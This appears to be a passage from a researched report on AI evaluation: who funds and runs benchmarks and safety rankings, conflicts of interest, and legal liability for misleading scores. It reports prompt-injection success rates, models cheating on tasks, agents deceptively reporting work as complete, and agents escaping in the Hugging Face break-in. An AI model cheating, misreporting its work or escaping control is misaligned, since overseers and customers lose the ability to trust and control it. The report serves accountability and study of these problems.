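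Google did very differently on another of the tracker's tests, which measures prompt injection, where attackers hide malicious instructions in a web page or document that an agent reads. Attackers succeeded within 15 attempts in 2.3% of cases against Google's Gemini 4 Argon, the best result, and in 94.3% against Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, the worst. A single grade for Google would hide both of its results, and a buyer choosing an agent to read incoming email needs to know the one for prompt injection.

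Direct tests are also uncertain, because the rate of cheating depends on how tempting the scenarios are. In October the Center for AI Safety released a rival test, CheatBench. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model 'cheats'* reports a cheating rate of 11% for Claude Opus 5.5, compared with 4.1% on Gray Swan's test. The next most honest model on CheatBench was Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 at 39%, so any OpenAI model CheatBench covered must have cheated at least that often. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* reports that OpenAI's models took the top four places on Gray Swan's test. CheatBench came out before GPT-6.2 Astra, but the older GPT-6 Astra also had a cheating rate below 10% on Gray Swan's test.

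Both tests found that Claude cheats relatively rarely and Grok often. This is fairly good evidence for those two conclusions, but much weaker evidence of how often any model would cheat in a customer's own work. TechRadar quotes Gray Swan's advice to aim for a rate very close to zero, since agents have chances to cheat many times a day. The advice is sensible, but a model that cheats 0.8% of the time in 25 artificial scenarios may cheat at a different rate in an office.

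Gray Swan says it funds its own public tests, controls the findings and has a published policy on conflicts of interest. It also sells private evaluations to AI developers. In November 2025, its co-founder Zico Kolter was chairing the OpenAI committee that can halt the company's releases, according to The Independent's *Who is Zico Kolter?*. A year later, an OpenAI model came first in Gray Swan's test for cheating. There is no evidence that the connection affected the result, and Nvidia did badly despite its partnership with Gray Swan. But Nvidia's worst result was not on any of the 12 benchmarks it helped to develop, so that result is weak evidence about whether those benchmarks are fair.

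Gray Swan releases its data under a licence that lets others examine and quote it, which helps outsiders find mistakes. One discrepancy is already visible. The launch announcement gives the lowest cheating rate as 0.7%, while later coverage gives 0.8% for a model that the announcement doesn't name. The difference hardly matters, but a dated record of changes would show whether Gray Swan had corrected a score, tested another model or made a typing error.

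### Objections and refusals

Mistral told Axios that the index penalises open models. Mistral lets customers download its models, adjust them and add the safety controls they need, and it argues that independent scrutiny of open models is a check on the power of a few companies. It has a point about one indicator, which measures whether a company prevents people from removing a model's safeguards, because this is hard for anyone who publishes a model's weights.

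But the objection explains only a small part of why Mistral ranked last. At the 2024 summit in Seoul, Mistral promised to publish a safety framework but had not done so when the institute collected its evidence. Its model also had the worst average on all four outside benchmark indicators. Customers can add their own controls, but iAfrica quotes Kolter telling reporters that a company hosting an open model wants to know the model has "reasonable alignment built in" by default.

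A company that refuses to answer faces little penalty beyond a lower grade. The institute can still grade the company without its help, but with less evidence. The company can then complain that the institute misunderstands it.

### Whether grades change conduct

Most claims that the index has changed companies' conduct come from the institute. Its president, Max Tegmark, told Axios that the survey is affecting companies' internal discussions and that more than half of them now take part, after showing little interest at first. But participation did not grow between the last two editions. Kulp reports that five of eight companies replied in December 2025 and five of nine in July 2026.

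Tegmark also told Kulp that Google had become more open about its whistleblowing policy. According to the institute, only Anthropic and OpenAI had published such a policy by mid-2026, so Google appears to have disclosed more to the index without making its policy public. That is a real but modest change. It doesn't show that Google treats whistleblowers better, and reviewers noted complaints of retaliation at the company.

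Meta is a more promising case. In its April 2026 framework, it promises to publish a document describing how its models should behave, which is something the index grades. Meta may be responding to its poor grade, but it had also changed its leadership, and the EU's voluntary code for AI developers asks for similar information. The timing alone can't show why Meta made the change, but notes from the meetings where it was decided would.

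Companies may write policies to please the people who rate them. The Future of Life Institute advises each company on how to improve its future scores "with relatively modest effort". Following some of this advice, such as giving OpenAI's safety advisers authority that executives can't override, would change who holds power. Following other advice, such as publishing a whistleblowing policy, can produce a document that employees don't trust. Reviewers found that the records of several companies, including Meta and OpenAI, didn't match their policies.

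SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, a technology company from the United Arab Emirates, and then rated it. G42 came third with 24%, ahead of Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. Stelling and colleagues disclose SaferAI's role, and there is an innocent explanation for the high rank, since people who study risk management should be able to help write a better framework. But the case shows that a company can rank high by learning what the rater looks for, and readers can't tell from the rating whether G42 is also safer than Google.

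Zhu traced 710 commitments through successive versions of companies' frameworks and found that 75% of the changes weakened or removed a commitment. The institute's reviewers also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened their commitments to pause. If companies were writing frameworks mainly to score well, one would expect their promises to have become stronger over time. Any pressure from the ratings was too weak to prevent these changes.

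Companies seem to care how the changes look, or at least to be better at announcing good news. Zhu found that developers' own accounts failed to clearly identify 70% of the weakened commitments, compared with 52% of the strengthened ones. The exact percentages are uncertain because an AI model did much of the initial coding and no second person coded the changes independently. The gap appeared in seven of the eight pairs of versions where Zhu could compare the two rates.

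Unannounced changes also make ratings go out of date without anyone noticing. Zhu found nine cases in which a company had replaced a document but kept the same web address or version label. A rater who scored the earlier text would have no reason to look again. SaferAI's published quotations would at least let a reader discover that a promise had disappeared, which a letter grade alone would not.

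## Who pays for, owns and runs the tests

Gray Swan sells evaluations to developers whose models it ranks, and SaferAI rated a safety framework it had helped to write. These are conflicts of interest, which arise when a publisher could gain from a particular result whether or not that result is accurate. A publisher with a conflict can still score honestly. Conflicts are hard to avoid in AI testing because developers have much of the money and control access to the models.

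A developer can gain influence over a test by funding it, since the publisher may hope for another contract. If the developer owns the questions, it can use them to prepare its models and decide who else sees them. It can also offer early access to an unreleased model, which a publisher needs to publish a score on launch day and may fear losing. It can also buy commercial services, such as private evaluations, from the organisation that ranks it.

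### OpenAI and FrontierMath

Epoch AI announced FrontierMath in November 2024 without mentioning OpenAI. In December, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored about 25%, compared with a previous best of 2%, and Epoch disclosed that OpenAI had supported the benchmark. Epoch published the full terms of that support only in January 2025, after public criticism, in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*.

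OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned them. It also had the solutions, except for a set of 50 problems that Epoch was still finalising. OpenAI would get only the questions for that set. Epoch could test any company's models and publish the results, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to show the problems to anyone else.

Epoch also needed permission to disclose OpenAI's role. It asked before the November announcement and got an answer in time for the o3 launch. OpenAI could therefore decide when the public learned that it had paid for a test on which it would be competing.

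Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems did not know either. *AI benchmarking organization criticized for waiting to disclose funding from OpenAI* (2025) reports that six contributors were unaware of OpenAI's exclusive access. It quotes Tamay Besiroglu, one of Epoch's founders, as saying that the contract limited what Epoch could disclose and that Epoch should have negotiated harder. The contract explains why Epoch didn't name OpenAI, but Epoch concedes in its own statement that it was allowed to tell contributors that an AI company was the sponsor, and it failed to tell all of them.

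Besiroglu also said that OpenAI had promised not to train on the problems, but only verbally. One commenter on *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, the online discussion that drew attention to the arrangement, argued that breaking a written promise would carry more legal risk. A developer that keeps such a promise can still benefit from having the problems. For example, it could run ten versions of a model on them and release the one that did best.

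The economist Paul Romer objected to the 50-problem set as well, complaining in *A Harsh Lesson About the World of Tech* that OpenAI would own and see even those questions. His objection is sound, because a company that has the questions can hire mathematicians to work out the answers. Epoch has a stronger safeguard in Tier 4, the hardest part of the benchmark, where it withheld 20 of the 48 private problems entirely.

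Epoch promised to disclose industry funding and data access publicly, and to tell future contributors about both before they take part. FrontierMath's page now mentions OpenAI's funding and exclusive access. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists paid work for OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Anthropic. One entry is a 2026 "data audit" of FrontierMath for OpenAI, presumably connected with the corrections Epoch released that June. If so, OpenAI helped pay for the corrections, after which its scores and those of other strong models rose.

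The list gives amounts for donations but not for commissioned work, so readers can't calculate how much Epoch depends on developers for funding. The largest donor is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, whose listed grants since 2022 total about $48 million, nearly half of it from October 2026.

### Access as a favour

Epoch AI tested GPT-5.4 before its release, which let it report a new FrontierMath record at launch. OpenAI also supplied free credits for the 32 GPT-5 runs in Epoch's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* (2025). Both arrangements gave the public information it would otherwise have got later or not at all, but OpenAI could decline to repeat them.

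*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) points out that developers decide who gets access to their models and in what form, and that researchers who probe the models risk losing access or facing legal threats. This power can influence evaluators even when developers make no threats. METR's investigators acknowledged that worry about discouraging other companies had affected some of their decisions when they wrote about the Hugging Face break-in.

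Developers can also refuse to take tests whose rules they dislike. In First Proof, a test organised by mathematicians, only OpenAI and three academic groups agreed to the second round's stricter protocol, according to Scientific American. The organisers kept control of the test but learned nothing about how other companies' models would perform under those rules.

### Arena becomes a business

Arena began in 2023 as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley. Grants and donations paid for it at first, according to *LMArena lands $1.7B valuation four months after launching its product*. When the founders announced in 2025 that they were forming a company, they had not settled on a business model, but they expected AI companies to want LMArena's evaluations. Investors valued the company at $600 million in its first funding round that May, SiliconANGLE (2025) reported.

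In September 2025 the company introduced a paid service. LMArena's *AI Evaluations* says customers get a detailed analysis of how Arena's users respond to their models, samples of the feedback and guaranteed delivery times. In January 2026 Arena raised $150 million at a valuation of $1.7 billion. The Information's *AI Evaluation Startup LMArena Valued at $1.7 Billion in New Funding Round* names OpenAI, Google, xAI and Microsoft as customers, and TechCrunch reports that Arena also takes money from Anthropic.

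Arena's annualised revenue, which projects recent income over a full year, rose from $30 million in December to $100 million in June, according to The Next Web's *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (2026). Customers pay for what they use, so a developer unhappy with its rank could cut its spending quickly.

Anastasios Angelopoulos, Arena's chief executive, told TechCrunch that Arena competes "for the same dollar" as Mercor, Surge AI and Scale AI, whose human workers help developers refine their models. Arena's paid service can therefore help a developer improve a model that Arena will later rank.

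Arena separates this business from the public ranking mainly through promises. It says that it evaluates every public model by the same method, regardless of commercial interest, and that the leaderboard will remain free. Its rules also prevent developers from stopping the test of a public model once it has begun, so a paying customer can't suppress a bad result that way. At least 20% of comparisons must be between two public models, so up to 80% can include an unreleased model that a developer is testing privately.

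Arena's paid and public evaluations rely on the same community of voters. The research firm Sacra treats this as reassuring in *Neutrality Built Into Arena's Model*, because the paid service runs under the same rules as the public one. But customers can also pay to learn the tastes of the voters who will determine their public rank. Arena's published rules don't require an outside audit, separate staff for the paid service or a public list of customers.

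Arena has a strong commercial reason to be fair. Developers advertise their rank because the public trusts it, and a proven case of favouritism could destroy Arena's business. Outsiders can recalculate the public scores from the votes Arena releases, so changing a customer's score would be risky. Advice to a customer, or a rule change that suits one, would be much harder to detect.

Some investors have stakes in both a company that ranks AI models and a company whose models it ranks. When the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz invested in Arena, Midha (2025) wrote in *Investing in LMArena* that "no enterprise will bet their business on systems evaluated by their own creators". According to TechCrunch, the firm has also invested in OpenAI, whose models Arena ranks. There is no sign that the firm has tried to influence the ranking.

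In October 2026 Arena also began grading safety. Its *Product Changelog* describes an Alignment Index that measures whether agents take unauthorised actions, make false attributions or deceptively report a task as complete. A bad result on this index could embarrass a customer more than a lower ranking for writing style.

Design Arena, which also relies on users' votes, has the same business model as Arena. Sacra's *Design Arena* estimates that the leaderboard reached $60 million in annualised revenue in July 2026, mainly from contracts with leading AI developers.

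### Developers, data sellers and campaigners

Developers also write tests themselves. OpenAI wrote FrontierScience, a set of hard science questions, and its own GPT-5.2 came first, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 tops OpenAI's new FrontierScience test but struggles with real research problems*. OpenAI chose the questions and could see its model's results before deciding whether to publish them. GPT-5.2 may still have been the best model, and the test also exposed its weakness at research.

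OpenAI has also acted as an auditor of a benchmark it competed on. It selected the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, reported its own models' scores on them and later advised other developers to stop reporting theirs. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the evaluation non-profit Humane Intelligence, criticises how "companies write their own tests and they grade themselves", according to Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations*.

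Companies that sell training data have a different reason to publish benchmarks. A test that exposes a weakness in current models can create demand for data that would fix it. Sacra says public benchmarks help Surge AI and Mercor sell their other products. Meta owns 49% of Scale AI, which sells training data and publishes SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark that Meta's rivals quote.

An advocacy group may gain from giving low grades. The Future of Life Institute campaigns for restrictions on AI development, and poor marks for the companies support its case. But leaving the existential risk domain out of its grading hardly changes the order of the companies, so the institute's views probably affect how low the grades are more than which company comes first.

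### Why publishers take the money

Good tests are expensive to write. Epoch approached several potential funders for FrontierMath before it agreed terms with OpenAI, which provided technical expertise as well as money. Without that agreement, the benchmark might have been smaller or might never have existed. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* calls philanthropic support for independent testing unpredictable and insufficient.

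The cost of testing is a good reason to accept a developer's money, but a much weaker reason to give that developer exclusive access or control over disclosure, since a funder can pay for questions without seeing the answers. Coefficient Giving's grants to Epoch show that large sums can also come from funders other than developers, although few publishers have such a donor.

Governments also run tests. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology has started a programme that tests models on questions their developers have not seen, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program*. A public agency doesn't rely on developers as customers, though it still needs access to their models.

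### Existing safeguards

Disclosure is the easiest safeguard. *IBIB* (2026), a benchmark from the software company Iterate.ai, states that the company competes with some of the 11 systems ranked, that none of its own products were tested and that no supplier provided credits or early access. It also names the maintainer as accountable for the answer key and acknowledges that outsiders can't disprove results based on private questions. These disclosures alone don't let readers check the scores.

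*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) recommends stricter protections, borrowed partly from financial auditing. Payment must not depend on the result, staff should wait before moving between an auditor and a company it audits, and auditors should face limits on selling that company other services. Public registers would list conflicts of interest. The paper notes that many AI experts own shares in leading developers, so excluding everyone with a financial interest could leave too few qualified auditors.

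Epoch comes fairly close to having a public register. It says that it insists on editorial independence and doesn't lobby, and it discloses that it holds some AI and semiconductor shares. Limits on other services would be harder for Arena, because its business is selling evaluations to developers. Credit rating agencies face a similar problem when the companies they rate pay them.

### Opportunity and evidence

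*The Benchmark Trap* cites both FrontierMath and Llama 4 as warnings that powerful companies use benchmarks for their own ends, while accepting that widespread intentional misconduct is hard or impossible to prove. The two cases differ because Meta admitted using a special version of its model on Arena, whereas in the FrontierMath case hidden funding and privileged access were established, but not a distorted score.

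There is some direct evidence that OpenAI's funding did not lead Epoch to favour it. In early 2025 OpenAI reported that o3-mini had solved 32% of FrontierMath, but Epoch published a score of only 11%. Both figures could be correct, because OpenAI had given the model far more time to reason than customers could get. But Epoch would be unlikely to publish the lower score if it were trying to please its funder.

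Epoch AI can test whether access helped OpenAI's models by comparing their results on the problems OpenAI has with their results on those Epoch withholds. Epoch's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that GPT-5.2 Pro solved 5 of the 28 problems OpenAI had and 10 of the 20 it lacked. Epoch found no evidence of overfitting, which here means doing better on familiar problems than on new ones.

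The withheld problems were probably easier, which could hide a small benefit from access. If the two sets were equally hard and access made no difference, a gap this large in either direction would occur only about 3% of the time. Epoch could look for such a benefit by comparing this gap with the one for Google's and Anthropic's models, whose developers had neither set.

The comparison on the easier tiers is also imprecise. GPT-5.4 Pro led by ten points on the problems whose solutions OpenAI had, but the margin of error is about 15 points, so the true advantage could be zero or large enough to change a ranking.

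Models also show little sign of doing better on questions written by their own developer's models. *SemVerBench* (2026), a test of the rules for choosing compatible software versions, took many of its questions from AI models. No model did significantly better on questions from its own family, and Gemini did worse, scoring 70.0% on its own family's questions and 83.9% on those from other families. But each family contributed only 60 questions, so the study could easily have missed an advantage of five or ten points. It is also weak evidence about what happens when a company deliberately chooses favourable questions.

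Scores that developers report for their own models are more suspect. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) cites research showing that outside evaluations often produce substantially lower scores. Some of the difference comes from prompts and settings, as with o3-mini, but developers choose both and know which results will look good.

The audit of Arena by Singh and colleagues found that unequal access to tests and data gave some developers an advantage. It did not show that payment had changed a score, and it could not have tested the effect of Arena's paid service, which started months later. A better test would compare developers' ranks before and after they became customers with the ranks of developers that never paid. Outsiders would need Arena's customer list and contract dates to do this.

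## Who can be held liable under current law

To win in court, a claimant needs a legal rule that covers the case and usually must also show that the defendant caused a loss. A publisher's conflict of interest does not necessarily break the law, and neither does a developer's incorrect score. In the United States, developers are easier to hold liable than publishers because they use scores to sell products and shares, whereas most publishers release their scores for free.

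No public lawsuit or enforcement action appears to depend on a frontier model's benchmark or leaderboard score. The general rules are well established, but predicting how courts would apply them to such a score is partly guesswork.

### What investors must prove

Rule 10b-5 is the main US rule against securities fraud. An investor who sues under it must show that a company made a false or misleading statement about a fact that a reasonable investor would have thought important, and that the company meant to deceive or, in most courts, was reckless. The investor must also have relied on the statement when buying or selling the company's securities, and lost money because of it. If the shares trade on an efficient market, courts presume that the price reflected the statement, so the investor does not need to have read it. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the markets,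 does not have to prove reliance or loss.

Suppose a listed developer announces a score of 80% on a coding benchmark, but its own logs show that a quarter of the passes came from copied answers. If its executives had seen the logs, the announcement was a half-truth, which the rule covers. If nobody had looked, an investor suing the developer would have to argue that failing to look was reckless, not just careless. The investor would also have to separate the correction's effect on the share price from the effects of other events that day.

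The rule is stricter for share offerings. Section 11 of the Securities Act makes a company liable for a materially false statement in its registration statement, even if the mistake was honest. Anthropic published its filing in October 2026 for an offering that could raise $100 billion or more, according to Asianet Newsable's *US FTC Escalates AI Safety Investigation, Demands Testimony From Anthropic Executives*. If a filing like this contained a wrong score that mattered to investors, buyers in that offering would not need to prove intent. The company could still reduce the damages by showing that the share price fell for another reason.

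The SEC has acted against "AI washing", or exaggerating what a company does with AI. In March 2024 two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, agreed to pay a combined $400,000 to settle such charges. Those cases concerned whether the firms used AI as they said they did, not how well a model had scored.

### Deceptive claims to customers

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against deceptive business practices without proving intent. It must show that a claim or omission was likely to mislead reasonable customers and was material, meaning likely to affect their choices. Advertisers also need a reasonable basis for a factual claim before they make it, so a developer that advertises a score without checking it may break the law even if the score turns out to be correct.

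Two FTC cases involved accuracy claims similar to benchmark claims. In 2024 the agency accused IntelliVision of claiming without evidence that its facial recognition software was among the most accurate on the market. The agency cited a public test by the National Institute of Standards and Technology in which the company's algorithms did not rank in the top hundred. In 2025 the FTC accused Workado of advertising a detector of AI-written text as 98% accurate when independent testing had found 53% accuracy on general-purpose content. Both companies settled and agreed not to make such claims without evidence. These cases suggest that the FTC could treat a misleading benchmark score like any other advertising claim, although a wrong accuracy figure is easier to prove than an unfair choice of scaffold.

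Rival developers can sue under the Lanham Act, the federal law on false advertising between businesses. A rival must show that an advertisement contained a false or misleading statement of fact, that the statement was likely to influence buyers, and that it hurt the rival's sales or reputation. Courts usually presume that a literally false statement deceived people. If the statement was true but misleading, the rival normally needs evidence of what buyers understood, such as a survey. OpenAI's claim of 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 would probably count as true but misleading, because the model did get that score in one setup.

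Customers can't sue under the Lanham Act. The Supreme Court said in *Lexmark v. Static Control* (2014) that this is true even of a business misled by its supplier into buying an inferior product. Customers can't sue under the FTC Act either, so they have to rely on contracts, ordinary fraud law and state consumer laws.

Buyers have sued companies over computer benchmarks. In 2014, Intel agreed to pay some buyers of Pentium 4 computers $15 each over claims that it had manipulated benchmark scores. In 2019, Samsung settled for up to $10 per phone with Galaxy S4 owners, who alleged that the phone ran faster when it detected a benchmarking app. Both companies denied wrongdoing, and because the cases settled, neither case produced a ruling on when gaming a benchmark is fraud.

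### The FTC's demands and California's suit

In October 2026 the FTC confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible consumer protection violations, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* reports that the agency wants documents on security incidents and safeguards, along with some of the companies' marketing materials. If the FTC compares the marketing with the incident records, it could find that a company promised more safety than it had evidence for. The subpoenas are not findings that either company broke the law, and the agency has not publicly accused either of misstating a test result.

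California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November over the break-in at Hugging Face. California claims that OpenAI created a public nuisance and violated the state's Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Under the second claim, the state alleges that OpenAI made misleading statements about the safety of its development and testing, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports that Bonta accuses the company of assuring the public of strict controls and constant oversight while it missed or ignored signs that agents were escaping.

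The disputed statements concern how OpenAI ran its tests, not the scores. OpenAI's admission that it was not monitoring the models' reasoning at the time helps California's case, but the state must still show what OpenAI had promised and that the promise was likely to mislead people. According to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), OpenAI responded that the suit singles it out over a problem that every major developer has identified, and that it has since published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards. No court has ruled on the claims.

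California is asking for up to $2,500 per violation from each defendant, as well as any profits from the alleged misconduct. The maximum penalty depends on how the court counts violations. It would be $250 million per defendant if the court counted 100,000 misled customers as one violation each, but $25,000 if it counted ten false statements instead.

Florida's suit against OpenAI, filed in June, alleges that the company evaluated GPT-4o for only one week and that Sam Altman personally overruled safety staff who wanted more time, according to Fox Business' *5 most explosive claims from Florida's lawsuit against OpenAI, Sam Altman*. PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026) lists deceptive practices, negligence and fraudulent misrepresentation among the legal grounds. A rushed test is not deceptive in itself, but it could be part of a deception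 if the company had told customers that its testing was thorough.

### State laws on safety reporting

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws specifically for developers of frontier models. All three laws require developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments when they release a model. The summaries must include the results and the extent to which outside evaluators took part.

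California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, as reproduced by Public.Law, also bars developers from making any "materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk" from their frontier models, or about how they manage that risk. Large developers must not misstate how well they follow their own safety frameworks either. The rule exempts good-faith statements that were reasonable under the circumstances.

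A developer would very likely break the rule if it reported that its model raised novices' success in a simulated biological attack by 5 percentage points when its own results showed 30. If the wrong number came from a faulty grading program that the developer had carefully checked, the exemption would probably apply. It would be much harder to invoke if the developer had already read an audit that found the program faulty.

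A false coding score would normally fall outside these laws. They define catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of a few listed things, such as giving expert-level help with a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight or evading its developer's control. Coding ability may be relevant to cyberattacks, but a coding score of 80% instead of 70% in a launch table doesn't directly measure the risk of such an incident.

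Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) compares the three laws. PolicyRisk's *New York S 8828* and National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance* give the starting dates for the ban on false statements in New York and Illinois.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on false statements starts | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027 |
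| Deadline for reporting serious incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Yearly outside audit | No | No | From January 2028 |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

Only California's law was in force in early December 2026. The California, New York and Illinois laws could all face a federal challenge, because President Trump has directed federal agencies to contest state AI laws they consider too burdensome. DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) describes the New York and California laws as prime targets.

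California's penalty is small for companies of this size. According to an analysis by the California State Assembly, legislators cut the maximum from $10 million to $1 million and added the good-faith exemption. That maximum is 0.001% of the $100 billion that Anthropic's share offering could raise. Bad publicity from a proven false statement would probably cost a developer more than the penalty.

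The threshold of 10^26 operations creates a larger gap. Anthropic says most of its 2026 Claude models fall below it, so false statements about the risks of those models may be outside the ban. Illinois counts the computation used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as original training, so some models that appear to fall below the threshold may actually exceed it.

Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* is the most useful law for checking test results. It requires large developers to publish their summaries in a machine-readable format "to facilitate verification of model claims". The yearly auditor must have no financial interest in the developer, and the auditor's payment can't depend on the result. The developer must give the auditor access to unredacted documents and publish a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it. The audit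 covers compliance with the entire section that includes the ban on false statements, so an auditor would have reason to compare published results with internal ones. But the Act doesn't explicitly require the auditor to rerun tests.

These laws give a misled buyer little direct help. Only the state attorney general can enforce the Illinois Act, and California's attorney general seeks the penalties under that state's law. New York's law excludes falls in share value from recoverable property damage, according to PolicyRisk. None of the three laws regulates publishers of benchmarks or safety rankings as such.

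Developers can also weaken the frameworks that states would judge them against. California requires a large developer to publish and justify any material change to its framework within 30 days, and signatories to the EU's Code of Practice must send each update to regulators. Neither rule requires a list of every changed commitment. Zhu found that developers' own accounts of their changes often leave some out, so an official who relied on those accounts could miss the removal of a promised test.

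### The European Union

Article 51 of the EU's AI Act, one of the provisions that involve benchmarks, covers general-purpose models with "high impact capabilities". It presumes that a model has them if its training took more than 10^25 operations (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025, *Catastrophic Liability*). This threshold is a tenth of the American one. The Act requires developers to run evaluations that reflect the state of the art, document the results and reduce the risks they find.

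The Code of Practice sets out how a developer can meet these duties. Signing it is voluntary, but a developer that signs can rely on the Code to show regulators that it complies with the Act. A developer that doesn't sign has to show this in some other way.

Developers have had these duties since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026. It can fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, including for answering a request with incorrect or misleading information. For a company with $50 billion in revenue, 3% is $1.5 billion, far more than any single penalty under the three state laws. But these powers mainly cover what a developer gives to regulators. A flattering score in a launch announcement is more likely to break the EU's separate rules on misleading advertising.

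The EU abandoned a proposed AI Liability Directive in early 2025. Its new Product Liability Directive covers software placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and lets people claim for injuries, damage to private property and lost private data. A company whose only loss is overpaying for a weak model can't claim under it.

### Voluntary tests as evidence of reasonable care

A test that no law requires can still matter in a negligence case, where the claimant argues that the defendant caused harm by failing to take reasonable care. Kierans and colleagues argue that voluntary AI standards already have legal force because American courts may use them to decide what a reasonable company would do.

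In a 1932 case, a tugboat had no working radio receiver, which could have picked up storm warnings. Many other tugs had no radio either, but the court held that the owner had been careless because a radio cost little compared with the cargo at risk. The judge, Learned Hand, later expressed this idea as a formula. A precaution is reasonable if its cost B is less than P × L, where P is the probability of the harm it would prevent and L is the size of the loss. If monitoring an evaluation costs $50,000 and removes a 2% chance that an agent will do $10 million of damage, P × L is $200,000, so a developer that skips the monitoring looks careless.

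Either side could use a benchmark as evidence in such a case. If most developers tested their agents for prompt injection before letting them read email, a claimant could cite that practice against a developer that did not. The developer might defend itself with a good score on another test, and the claimant could reply that an audit had found that test unreliable. The phrase "legal force" slightly overstates the standard's effect, since the judge or jury can reject it. The tugboat case shows that following common practice is not always enough to avoid liability.

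California requires large AI developers to describe how they incorporate industry-consensus best practices into their safety frameworks, and to comply with those frameworks. A developer that writes a voluntary test into its framework can therefore become legally obliged to run it. In New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, the legislature states its intent that developers take "due care" in proportion to foreseeable risks. A claimant could quote this when arguing about what care was reasonable.

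Negligence suits a victim like Hugging Face better than a disappointed customer, because courts generally don't allow negligence claims for purely financial losses. Negligent misrepresentation is an exception.

### Claims against publishers

A reader who loses money because of a carelessly compiled leaderboard would probably sue for negligent misrepresentation. The usual statement of the rule is section 552 of the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, an influential summary of American case law. The rule applies to someone who, in the course of business, supplies false information to guide others in their transactions and fails to use reasonable care in obtaining or communicating it. The reader must have justifiably relied on the information and lost money as a result.

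A reader who has no contract with the publisher can sometimes hold it liable, but only if the reader belongs to a limited group that the publisher meant to guide or knew its client would pass the information to. An evaluator that prepares a private report for a hospital choosing between two models clearly has such a group in mind. The publisher of a free website with millions of visitors usually doesn't, and courts have been reluctant to make publishers liable to everyone who might read their work. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), people who became seriously ill after relying on a mushroom guide lost their case against its publisher because it had no duty to check the book's accuracy. A benchmark publisher is in a weaker position than Putnam if it wrote and ran the tests itself.

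Disclaimers also make it harder to hold a publisher liable. If the publisher warns that a leaderboard's scores are preliminary or unsuitable for buying decisions, a court may find that the reader was not justified in relying on them. A disclaimer gives much less protection to a publisher that knew a score was false.

Arena might also invoke Section 230, a federal law that protects websites from liability for content that others supply. In *Kimzey v. Yelp* (2016), a federal appeals court applied it to star ratings that Yelp had calculated from users' reviews. Arena could argue that the same reasoning covers its ranking. But Arena chooses the pairings and adjusts the scores for style, so a court might treat the ranking as partly Arena's own work.

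A developer with a bad grade could sue the publisher for defamation if a false statement of fact had damaged its reputation. A grade of F is mostly an opinion, which American law protects unless it implies facts that someone could prove false. The statement that Google scored 0.00 on a benchmark is a factual claim. Even so, a prominent developer would probably count as a public figure in a debate about AI safety, and would have to show that the publisher knew the statement was false or seriously doubted it. An honest mistake in a spreadsheet would not meet that standard. If Google sent proof of the mistake and the publisher kept repeating the number, the case would be much stronger.

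Product disparagement covers false statements about a product rather than about the company that makes it. The developer would normally have to prove that the publisher knew the statement was false or was reckless about whether it was true, and identify specific financial losses, such as an order that a customer cancelled because of the score. These rules protect honest critics from lawsuits by rich companies, but they may also leave a developer with no remedy for a careless mistake that lost it business.

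### A buyer misled by a version nobody could get

Suppose a developer launches a model and advertises that it ranks second on a leaderboard. A software company sees the leaderboard and signs a one-year, $2 million contract with the developer. It then learns that the ranked version was tuned for chat and never released, as happened with Llama 4. The service it received was worth $1.4 million, so it overpaid by $600,000.

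The buyer's first recourse is its contract with the developer. If the contract promises the version that earned the score, a buyer that received a different one has a straightforward claim for breach. More often, standard terms disclaim promises about performance and make the written contract the whole agreement, which usually excludes the advertisement.

The buyer could still sue the developer for fraud, which such terms often don't prevent. The developer knew that the versions differed, so the dispute would be over whether it meant buyers to think they were the same. A prominent label such as "experimental" would help the developer more than a footnote would. The developer would also argue that a company spending $2 million should have tried the public model first. If the buyer won, it could probably recover about $600,000. It might also seek some of its money back under a state law such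 as California's Unfair Competition Law. A company that had downloaded the model for free could claim at most the cost of the work it had wasted.

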